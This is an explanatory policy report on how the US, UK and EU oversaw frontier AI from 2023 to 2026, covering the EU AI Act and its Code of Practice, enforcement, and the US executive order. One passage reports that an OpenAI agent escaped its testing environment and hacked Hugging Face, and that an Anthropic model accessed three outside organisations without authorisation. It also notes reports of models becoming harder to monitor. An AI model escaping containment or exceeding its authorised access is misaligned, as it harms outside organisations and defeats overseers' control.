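# How the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union Approached Frontier AI Oversight in 2023 and 2024

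## What were the three governments trying to oversee, and with what tools?

Frontier AI is a policy term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023 and 2024, a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, built nearly all such models, and three governments tried to oversee this work in different ways. The European Union passed the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act. The United States collected public promises from the companies and then, by executive order, required developers of the most advanced models to report to the government. The United Kingdom founded a state institute to test the models and hosted the first of a series of international summits.

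### What a frontier model is

Twenty-eight countries and the EU came closest to an agreed definition at that first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which they endorsed and the UK government published, describes the frontier as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, together with some narrower systems that could cause harm. The definition has no numerical threshold, and a model at the frontier one year may well have fallen behind it by the next. That suits a diplomatic text but is awkward for a law, so lawmakers used their own terms. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products. The top tier of these, models with systemic risk, carries extra safety duties.

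The American term is "dual-use foundation model". President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines it as a broadly trained model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Adding safeguards does not exempt a model from the definition.

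Most frontier models of the period were large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper written for the Bletchley summit and not a statement of policy, describes how companies make them. In pre-training, the model processes millions or billions of documents and repeatedly predicts the next word. Its predictions are random at first and improve as training corrects its errors. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller, carefully chosen set of data to suit it to particular tasks and make it behave as they want. Pre-training is expensive and uses most of the computing power. In 2023, developing one of the most capable models cost tens of millions of pounds in total, and the cost was expected to reach hundreds of millions or even billions soon, which partly explains why there were so few companies to oversee.

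Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). By the UK government's figures, it had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade. Extra compute and data improve a model's next-word predictions so regularly that researchers speak of "scaling laws". But nobody could forecast which abilities would come with that improvement, and users often discovered them after release. Compute is therefore only a rough guide to what a finished model can do, but developers can estimate it before training starts. Lawmakers who use it set a compute threshold, an amount above which a rule applies or is presumed to apply.

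Looking inside a model reveals little about what it can do, because its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, up to hundreds of billions of them) do not map neatly onto concepts that people understand. Developers and governments therefore rely on model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model behave dangerously or to break its safeguards. Testers can show that a model has some ability, but their failure to find one proves little, because a better prompt, access to a web browser or a "scaffold" (software that lets a model plan and act in steps) may bring it out later at a small fraction of the original training cost. A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

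### Why governments acted in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, treats the release as a watershed, partly because so many people used ChatGPT and partly because it could do many different tasks. Regulators had been thinking about social media recommendation algorithms and programs built for one job, but ChatGPT could draft a letter, write code and answer exam questions.

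GPT-4 followed in March 2023, only months after its predecessor, GPT-3.5. It scored around the human median on calculus questions, where GPT-3.5 had scored below most humans. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, later called ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).

Some of the most prominent warnings came from people in the field. In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training anything larger than GPT-4. On 30 May the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that month. Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris also convened the heads of Google,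 Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

A more ordinary regulatory worry was that companies carried out most tests of the most advanced models themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results. "We should not rely on them marking their own homework", Sunak said in October 2023. The UK government compared the companies' incentives to those behind carbon emissions, because a developer racing its competitors gains from releasing early, while society bears much of the harm if something goes wrong.

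### Which harms they named

Three dangers recur in the official texts: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control. Biden's order includes all three in its definition of a dual-use foundation model. Such a model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or evade human oversight through deception. The Bletchley Declaration singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and adds "unintended issues of control". The corresponding passage in the EU's AI Act is Recital 110, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the lawmakers' reasons. It covers models that copy themselves or interfere with critical infrastructure, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

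The evidence for these dangers was uneven in 2023, as the UK government largely acknowledged. It was strongest for cybercrime. Criminals were already using AI to impersonate voices and write persuasive scam messages, and skilled attackers were using it to save time, although the models often gave them wrong or useless answers. On weapons, studies had found that models could help people acquire biological and chemical materials and plan experiments, but the studies had not controlled for what the same person could do with a web search, and the laboratory work remained a serious obstacle. Loss of control was the most disputed danger. No system at the time could persist and replicate on its own across computer networks. Many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, while many others thought it a real possibility and perhaps a permanent one.

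The three governments were acting more on a forecast of harm than on a record of it, which helps explain why so much of what they built in these two years was meant to gather information. Ritchie and colleagues report that some critics of this framing argued that rules aimed at the frontier would centralise power, while others argued that the rules would focus effort on speculative national security risks. The official texts also mention bias, disinformation and threats to privacy, but governments did not need the idea of a frontier to worry about those.

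### Three tools and four properties

A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority can enforce. A voluntary commitment is a promise a company makes publicly to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. A safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI models. The British and American institutes had no regulatory powers. The table compares these three tools by four properties.

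| | Binding rule | Voluntary commitment | Safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the terms | A legislature, or an executive using powers it already has | The government and the companies, by agreement | The institute chooses its tests; the developer decides what access to give |
| Who can check | A public authority with legal powers | Nobody by right; outsiders depend on what companies disclose | The institute's staff, on models they can get access to |
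| What happens on a breach | A legal penalty | Embarrassment, and possibly a consumer-protection case | Nothing, since a developer owes the institute no legal duty |
| Who can undo it | Whoever has the power to repeal the rule | Each company, for itself | The government that set it up |

The EU's AI Act is the clearest case of a binding rule. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere had mostly produced ethics guidelines and recommendations, whereas the EU "opted for binding rules". The Act includes a section on supervising the providers of general-purpose models and a chapter on penalties, according to the contents list beside the European Commission's *Recital 110*. The EU would have to legislate again to repeal any of it. A US executive order is also binding, but a president can revoke a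 predecessor's order alone, and Biden's is no longer in force.

More durable oversight took longer to put in place. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. In the United States, companies signed up to voluntary commitments about eleven weeks after the White House met with chief executives in May 2023.

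The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises those companies made, including red-teaming before major releases, protecting unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who steals them can run) and publishing reports on what each new model can and cannot do. The document provides for no inspector and no penalties. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. When eight more firms joined in September, the White House called the arrangement "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

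Voluntary commitments may still be legally enforceable. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, a law firm's article, argues that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could treat a broken public promise as deception, as it has with privacy policies. The article offers a lawyer's interpretation of the agency's powers rather than reporting a case. Companies' freedom to drop the commitments is less hypothetical. FedScoop, a news outlet covering the US government, asked 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments under a new administration. Inflection AI said that its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

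A safety institute, by contrast, produces knowledge. The UK government wrote that its institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Its findings were meant to reach people who did have such powers, and to serve as an early warning. Ministers created it by announcement, inside the science and technology department, and could change it just as easily. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, according to its *Fourth progress report*.

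### Where each government stood in early 2023

The EU already had a bill, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021. The bill was built around uses of AI, with heavier duties for riskier uses. This approach suited general-purpose models poorly because they have no single use. But the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, were still considering the text and could amend it.

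In the United States, Congress had passed no AI statute for frontier models. Federal agencies had guidance in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) points out that the framework was voluntary and came out six months before the July commitments. Agencies could also apply existing law, such as anti-discrimination law. The only binding measure aimed at advanced AI was the export controls of October 2022, which kept the most advanced chips from China but did not restrict what American developers could train.

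British ministers left AI to existing regulators, such as Ofcom for communications, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office. A July 2022 policy paper, quoted by Ritchie and colleagues, set out the principle that the government would "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", and the March 2023 white paper kept to it. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for data science and AI, had already warned that the regulators were short of AI expertise and resources and coordinated poorly. None of the regulators was responsible for supervising a company while it trained a model.

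### Timeline, March 2023 to December 2024

- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- March 2023: The UK government publishes its white paper on AI regulation.
- 4 May 2023: The White House hosts the heads of four leading AI companies.
- June 2023: The European Parliament adds general-purpose AI to its version of the AI Act.
- June 2023: Sunak announces an international AI Safety Summit.
- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
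- 12 September 2023: Eight more companies join them.
- 26 October 2023: Sunak announces the UK AI Safety Institute.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 1–2 November 2023: Governments meet at Bletchley Park and issue the Bletchley Declaration.
- November 2023: The US government announces its own AI Safety Institute.
- December 2023: EU negotiators reach a political agreement on the AI Act.
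- 24 January 2024: The European Commission decides to set up the AI Office.
- February 2024: The UK government accepts that binding requirements may become necessary.
- 13 March 2024: The European Parliament votes for the AI Act.
- 1 April 2024: The UK and US announce a partnership on testing AI models.
- 21 May 2024: The Council of the EU approves the AI Act.
- 21–22 May 2024: Companies at the Seoul summit promise to adopt safety frameworks.
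- July 2024: Labour wins the UK election after promising binding rules for the most powerful models.
- 12 July 2024: The EU publishes the AI Act in its Official Journal.
- 1 August 2024: The AI Act enters into force.
- November 2024: Donald Trump wins the US presidential election.
- November 2024: The International Network of AI Safety Institutes holds its first meeting.
- December 2024: The UK and US institutes publish a joint pre-deployment test of OpenAI's o1 model.

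## What does the EU AI Act require of frontier developers, and how did it come to cover them?

The Commission's 2021 bill regulated uses of AI. It banned a few and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants, but had no rules for the general-purpose models behind them. Lawmakers added rules for these models during the 2023 negotiations. The rules bind any "provider", the Act's term for a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

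### How models got into the bill

EU lawmakers settle most laws in a "trilogue", where the Parliament and the Council negotiate over their separate versions of a bill with the Commission's help. Article 4b of the Council's version of the AI Act covered general-purpose AI systems that might be put to high-risk uses. It let the Commission adjust the requirements later through implementing acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under the member states' supervision. Article 28b of the Parliament's June 2023 version set requirements for "foundation models" that applied even before a model was built into a product, and it wrote those requirements into the law itself.

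Spain held the Council's rotating presidency that autumn and so negotiated for the member states. It worked towards a scheme in which obligations would rise with a model's potential impact. France, Germany and Italy, which had already distanced themselves from this approach, circulated a joint paper against it on 18 November. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called this a U-turn. The three governments wrote that the risks lay "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". They therefore wanted the law to deal with general-purpose systems and their uses, and to leave foundation models to "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct, based on principles that the G7 countries had just agreed. Each developer would publish a technical sheet on its model with the intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw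 up guidelines. Companies would face no sanctions at first and would risk them only after repeated breaches.

The three governments had a point about timing, since nobody had tested the norms that the Parliament wanted to put into statute. Their main argument is weaker, because a company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model cannot redo the model's training or inspect the data, so a law that covers only uses puts the duty on the party least able to carry it out. The dangers that governments named in 2023, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, also come from what a model can do, whatever its stated purpose. And a code with no penalty for a first breach would have resembled the promises that the White House collected in July.

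The Parliament wanted the rules written into the Act itself. Brando Benifei, one of the two members steering the bill, had said on 15 November that leaving foundation models to a future AI body and to implementing acts might break the deadlock, but that "delegating is not the desired scenario".

Ten days after the joint paper, the Spanish presidency sent member states a compromise, set out in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 28 November. The presidency described the obligations as "very limited" and made codes of practice the main way to comply. Neither the Council's nor the Parliament's earlier version had included such codes. This addressed the three governments' objections, but the law would still cover models, and a new AI Office inside the Commission would enforce the rules. The presidency also asked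 governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models and some measurement of energy use.

The trilogue was due to resume on 6 December, and negotiators reached a political agreement that month. The final law keeps the structure of the November text but changes several of its terms.

| Subject | Presidency text, 28 November 2023 | AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for presuming the top tier | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
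| Model evaluation | Duty on every provider of a general-purpose model | Duty only for models with systemic risk, and it now includes adversarial testing |
| Where the risks to assess may come from | Placing on the market, putting into service, use | Development, placing on the market, use |
| Marking of AI-generated output | Duty on model providers | Duty on providers of AI systems, under separate transparency rules |
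| Following a code of practice | Creates a legal presumption of compliance | Helps a provider show compliance, without a presumption |
| Open-source models | A question put to governments | Partial exemption, except for models with systemic risk |

These changes were better for smaller developers than for the largest ones. Smaller developers no longer had to evaluate their models. For the top tier, the changes lowered the threshold for entry, widened the duty to look for risks and reduced the legal protection developers gained from signing a code. France, Germany and Italy got the code they wanted, but as a way to meet legal duties backed by fines.

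### What every provider must do

Article 53 contains the duties for all general-purpose models. The first is that a provider must write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation covers how the company trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and the AI Office or a national authority can ask to see it. An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents. The November 2023 draft of that annex included the model's architecture and number of parameters, where the training data came from and how the developer filtered it, the computing power used, and any red-teaming.

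The provider must also prepare enough information for companies that want to build the model into their own products to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act. The provider may protect its trade secrets.

The other two duties concern training data. EU copyright law lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has opted out. A model provider must have a policy for finding and respecting those opt-outs, including through state-of-the-art technology. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it trained on, using a template from the AI Office. This summary is the only information the article requires providers to make public.

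Open-source developers are exempt from the two documentation duties if their licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish the weights along with information on the architecture and how to use the model. This exemption makes sense because much of what the documents would contain is already public. The copyright policy and training summary remain compulsory because published weights reveal very little about the training data. According to the European Commission's official online text of *Article 53*, the exemption ends once a model counts as posing systemic risk. Meta, for example, could not avoid the documentation duties for such a model by releasing its weights.

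### The extra duties for models with systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the risk must be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. The compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a model belongs in this tier. The text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* then gives its provider four more duties:

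- Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing (the Act's term for red-teaming).
- Assess possible systemic risks at EU level, trace their sources and mitigate them.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures.
- Protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against cyber threats to an adequate level.

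These duties mostly concern the process a provider must follow. Article 55 does not set a maximum level of risk, and a provider does not need a licence or other approval before it releases a model. The provider runs the tests and judges the results, and the Commission can challenge that judgement afterwards.

The third duty depends on what counts as a serious incident. The Act lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems in general, so it does not clearly cover an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers and leaves without destroying anything.

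A July 2026 press release from the European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, listed the risks the Commission had in mind: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

### How the Code of Practice works

A code of practice gives engineers the detail they need to apply terms such as "adequate" security and "state of the art" evaluation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" the drafting of codes and allows it to invite model providers and national authorities to take part. Civil society groups, academics, independent experts and companies that build on the models may support the work. The article does not specify who writes the text. Independent experts, whom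 the Commission appointed to chair working groups, drafted the first code.

The lawmakers set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, nine months after the Act entered into force. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself. Companies had good reason to take part, because they would have had less say in the Commission's rules, which might also have been stricter.

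The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024, before the Act was in force. A public consultation received 427 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session at the end of September. One of the four working groups covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered the assessment, technical mitigation and governance of systemic risk.

Their first draft, of 14 November 2024, had 36 pages. The second, of 19 December, had 66 pages and reorganised the text into commitments, measures and performance indicators. In the third draft, of 11 March 2025, 16 of the 18 commitments applied only to models with systemic risk, so a small developer could ignore most of the document. Each round involved written comments, plenary meetings and workshops with the providers. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and three weeks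 before the duties began to apply. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

A company signs the Code by having a senior executive complete a form. It can then rely on the Code to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, and that it trusts them more because they are open about their measures. It also promised that in the first months it would not treat every commitment a company had yet to carry out as a breach. If the Commission fines a signatory, it must take the company's commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount.

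However, signing the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. That comes only from following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models when the Code came out, so the Code was the only ready-made way to demonstrate compliance.

Companies that do not sign the Code have the same legal duties as those that do, but find it harder to prove compliance. They must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A company that rejects the Code will therefore probably still have to measure itself against it. The Commission may also approve a code through an implementing act,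 giving it "general validity" across the EU. The Act does not specify what that would mean for non-signatories. On one reading, they could no longer show compliance in any other way.

The commitment is also loose in other ways. A signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and each company decides again whether to sign an updated version.

Most of the large developers signed. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta did not sign.

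### Fines and dates

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million, and for one with €100 billion the ceiling would be €3 billion. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives four grounds for a fine, each of which requires intent or negligence:

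- breaking the Act's rules for models
- ignoring a request for information, or answering it with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failing to take a measure that the Commission has requested
- refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate

Three of the four grounds for fines concern obstruction, which suits a law whose regulator depends heavily on what companies tell it. The provider has a right to be heard before any fine is imposed, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

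Shortly before its powers began, the European Commission set out the procedure for using them in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). A provider gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests and an infringement looks likely on first examination. Such an order could hurt a frontier developer more than a fine because it would immediately stop sales.

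The rules took effect in stages:

- 1 August 2024: The AI Act enters into force.
- February 2025: The bans on certain AI practices take effect.
- 2 August 2025: The duties for general-purpose models begin to apply, with special rules for models already on the market.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties.
- 24 August 2026: The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information.

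For the whole of the year between August 2025 and August 2026, then, developers had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce.

### The enforcement record so far

According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. Three weeks later it used the mildest of these powers and sent providers requests for information. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision up to that point as very cooperative.

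Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to describe how they keep people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also wanted to know how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some.

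More than 30 companies received questions about copyright because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. This is the clearest evidence of how well developers complied during the year without enforcement. Publishing the summary is one of the simplest duties in the Act, and a template was available, but many developers still gave only sketchy information or none. If a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send another, and a fine then becomes possible.

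That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

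By mid-October Virkkunen had confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among those sent information requests. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents.

The text of the Act offers support to both sides of that dispute. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI agent was being tested when it got out. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development. The answer may depend largely on whether the models involved were already on sale in Europe. Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not comment on which versions were available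 in the EU.

In November the Commission sent the two companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions and an open letter from three civil society organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to move from requests to model evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market. As of late November, the only publicly known steps were requests and follow-up questions. These show that the Commission can make the largest American developers explain their conduct, which the voluntary arrangements could not do, but they do not yet show that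 any company has made a model safer because of the Act.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU was amending the Act while its rules for models were still taking effect. The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package to simplify digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Commission said that consultations during 2025 had revealed problems in implementing the Act. The resulting regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

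The Omnibus mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for stand-alone systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the people depicted.

Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates, points out that the timetable for general-purpose models did not change. The Commission's consolidated text marks no amendments to Article 53, which sets the basic documentation and copyright duties, or Article 101, which sets the fines, so both remain as lawmakers adopted them in 2024. Under one change to Article 56, the Commission now decides whether a code of practice is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives.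 Previously, the AI Office and the Board assessed this together.

Another change expands what the AI Office supervises. When the same company develops both a general-purpose model and an AI system built on it, such as a chatbot, the AI Office alone oversees the system, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Commission's 2021 bill was meant to regulate high-risk uses, but in 2026 those rules did not yet apply, while the rules on models, a late addition, were in force.

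### Objections and replies

Companies and some scholars object that the Act requires too much, and European politicians worry that it holds back European firms in particular. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. Most of that criticism concerns the high-risk rules. The burden on models is narrower. The expensive duties apply to the top tier, and American companies that sell in Europe must meet the same requirements. Under European Commission guidelines, businesses that adapt an existing model become providers only in exceptional cases. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork, and the performance indicators in a code must reflect a company's size. The French company Mistral AI signed the Code, which suggests that it found the terms acceptable. Still, much of the cost of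 testing and securing a frontier model does not depend on the company's size, so a European developer that reaches the top tier will spend a larger share of its revenue on compliance than Google does.

The complaint that the Act is vague is fairer. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how much mitigation is enough. Defenders reply that the technology changes so fast that detailed rules would be out of date within months, and that the Code can supply the details and be updated. That is a reasonable answer for signatories, but Meta and other companies that did not sign must still guess what the Commission will accept. The Court of Justice, which will have the final say on any fine, has not yet had a case. Relying on the Code also moved many of the hardest decisions from the legislature to working groups that had less than a year to make them.

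The Commission defends the delay in enforcement by arguing that companies needed time to prepare and that the AI Office used that time to talk to them. Some companies did prepare, but the missing training-data summaries suggest that others waited until they could be fined. Both incidents also took place in the summer when the powers were only just taking effect. In hindsight, the delay looks like a mistake, although the lawmakers who agreed to it in 2023 were writing rules for chatbots and were probably not thinking of agents that break into other companies.

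Another question is whether the AI Office has enough people. The headline of Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* indicates that the Commission has been adding staff. The Commission can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and appoint outsiders to evaluate models. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser and opened a secure channel for employees to report violations.

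The open letter's signatories think this is not enough. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on how much compute a company used and what its evaluations found. Sunak's 2023 complaint about companies marking their own homework therefore applies to the binding law too, at least until the AI Office starts testing models itself.

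## What did the United States order companies to do?

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required AI developers only to report to the government. A company had to disclose which models it was training, how it protected them and the results of its own safety tests. It did not have to run any particular test, fix problems found in testing or wait for approval before releasing a model. By contrast, the EU's rules oblige developers to assess and reduce the risks of their models.

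Most of the order gives instructions to federal agencies. Gerald Connolly, a Democratic congressman who defended it, counted more than 100 actions for more than 50 agencies, according to the transcript in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Section 4.2 contains the duties for companies building frontier models.

### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or showed an intent to develop one, had to keep the government informed about three things:

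- their current and planned training, including the physical and cyber security around it
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and any steps the company had taken to improve those results or make the model more secure

Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, a model had to be reported if its training took more than 10^26 operations. A cluster had to be reported if it was in a single data centre, had very fast internal connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the model threshold in about twelve days, though real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum. Cluster reports could therefore alert officials to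 a company that was able to train a frontier model but had not reported one.

Until federal guidance on red-teaming was ready, the order required companies to report red-team results but not to run tests. Section 4.1 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, 270 days to write the guidance, and companies were then to report results from tests based on it. In the meantime, they had to report "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Companies also had to describe their security, but the order did not require them to improve it if it was poor.

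Section 4.2(a) did not authorize the Commerce Department to stop a company from developing or releasing a model. If a test result alarmed officials, they would have needed some other legal power to act on it.

The order did go further than the AI Act in one respect. American developers had to report while a model was still in training or only planned, whereas the AI Act mostly applies once a model is on the market. The US government could therefore learn about a model months before release. Section 4.2(c) also directed Commerce to propose rules that would have required American cloud companies to report any foreigner who rented their computers to train a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks.

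### The Korean War law behind the order

An executive order can impose legal duties on private companies only if the Constitution or Congress has given the president the power to do so, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in a note to clients, *The AI Executive Order*. For the reports on models and clusters, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950.

Biden relied on the information-gathering power in Title VII of that Act. This power is much milder than those in Title I, the best-known part of the Act, which lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other orders and, more controversially, make companies accept contracts. He used neither Title I nor Title III, which provides loans and subsidies to expand production. In the U.S. Code, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* entitles the president to obtain whatever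 information is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this includes information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Officials must first define the purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no adequate data already exist elsewhere. They must also keep a company's answers confidential if it asks, unless withholding them would harm national defence.

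A company that ignores a request faces a slow procedure, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industrial Base Surveys*. The bureau, the part of Commerce that ran the AI reporting, can issue a subpoena and then ask a federal court to enforce it. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer and far smaller than the EU's, so the threat of prison and of contempt of court probably mattered more. The bureau could also exempt a company less than a year old, which might have let a well-funded new laboratory avoid reporting.

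Republicans argued that Biden had stretched the Act too far. "What does this have to do with defense production?" asked Nancy Mace, who chaired the March 2024 hearing. She cited a letter in which the attorneys general of 20 states had told Commerce that the Act lets the government promote production but not control access to a new technology. She also said that the Act's powers were meant for wars and emergencies, and that the reporting had no natural end because AI was not going away. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired another House committee, found the president's use of the Act inconsistent because he had used it to demand reports on AI but not to speed up environmental permits for chip production.

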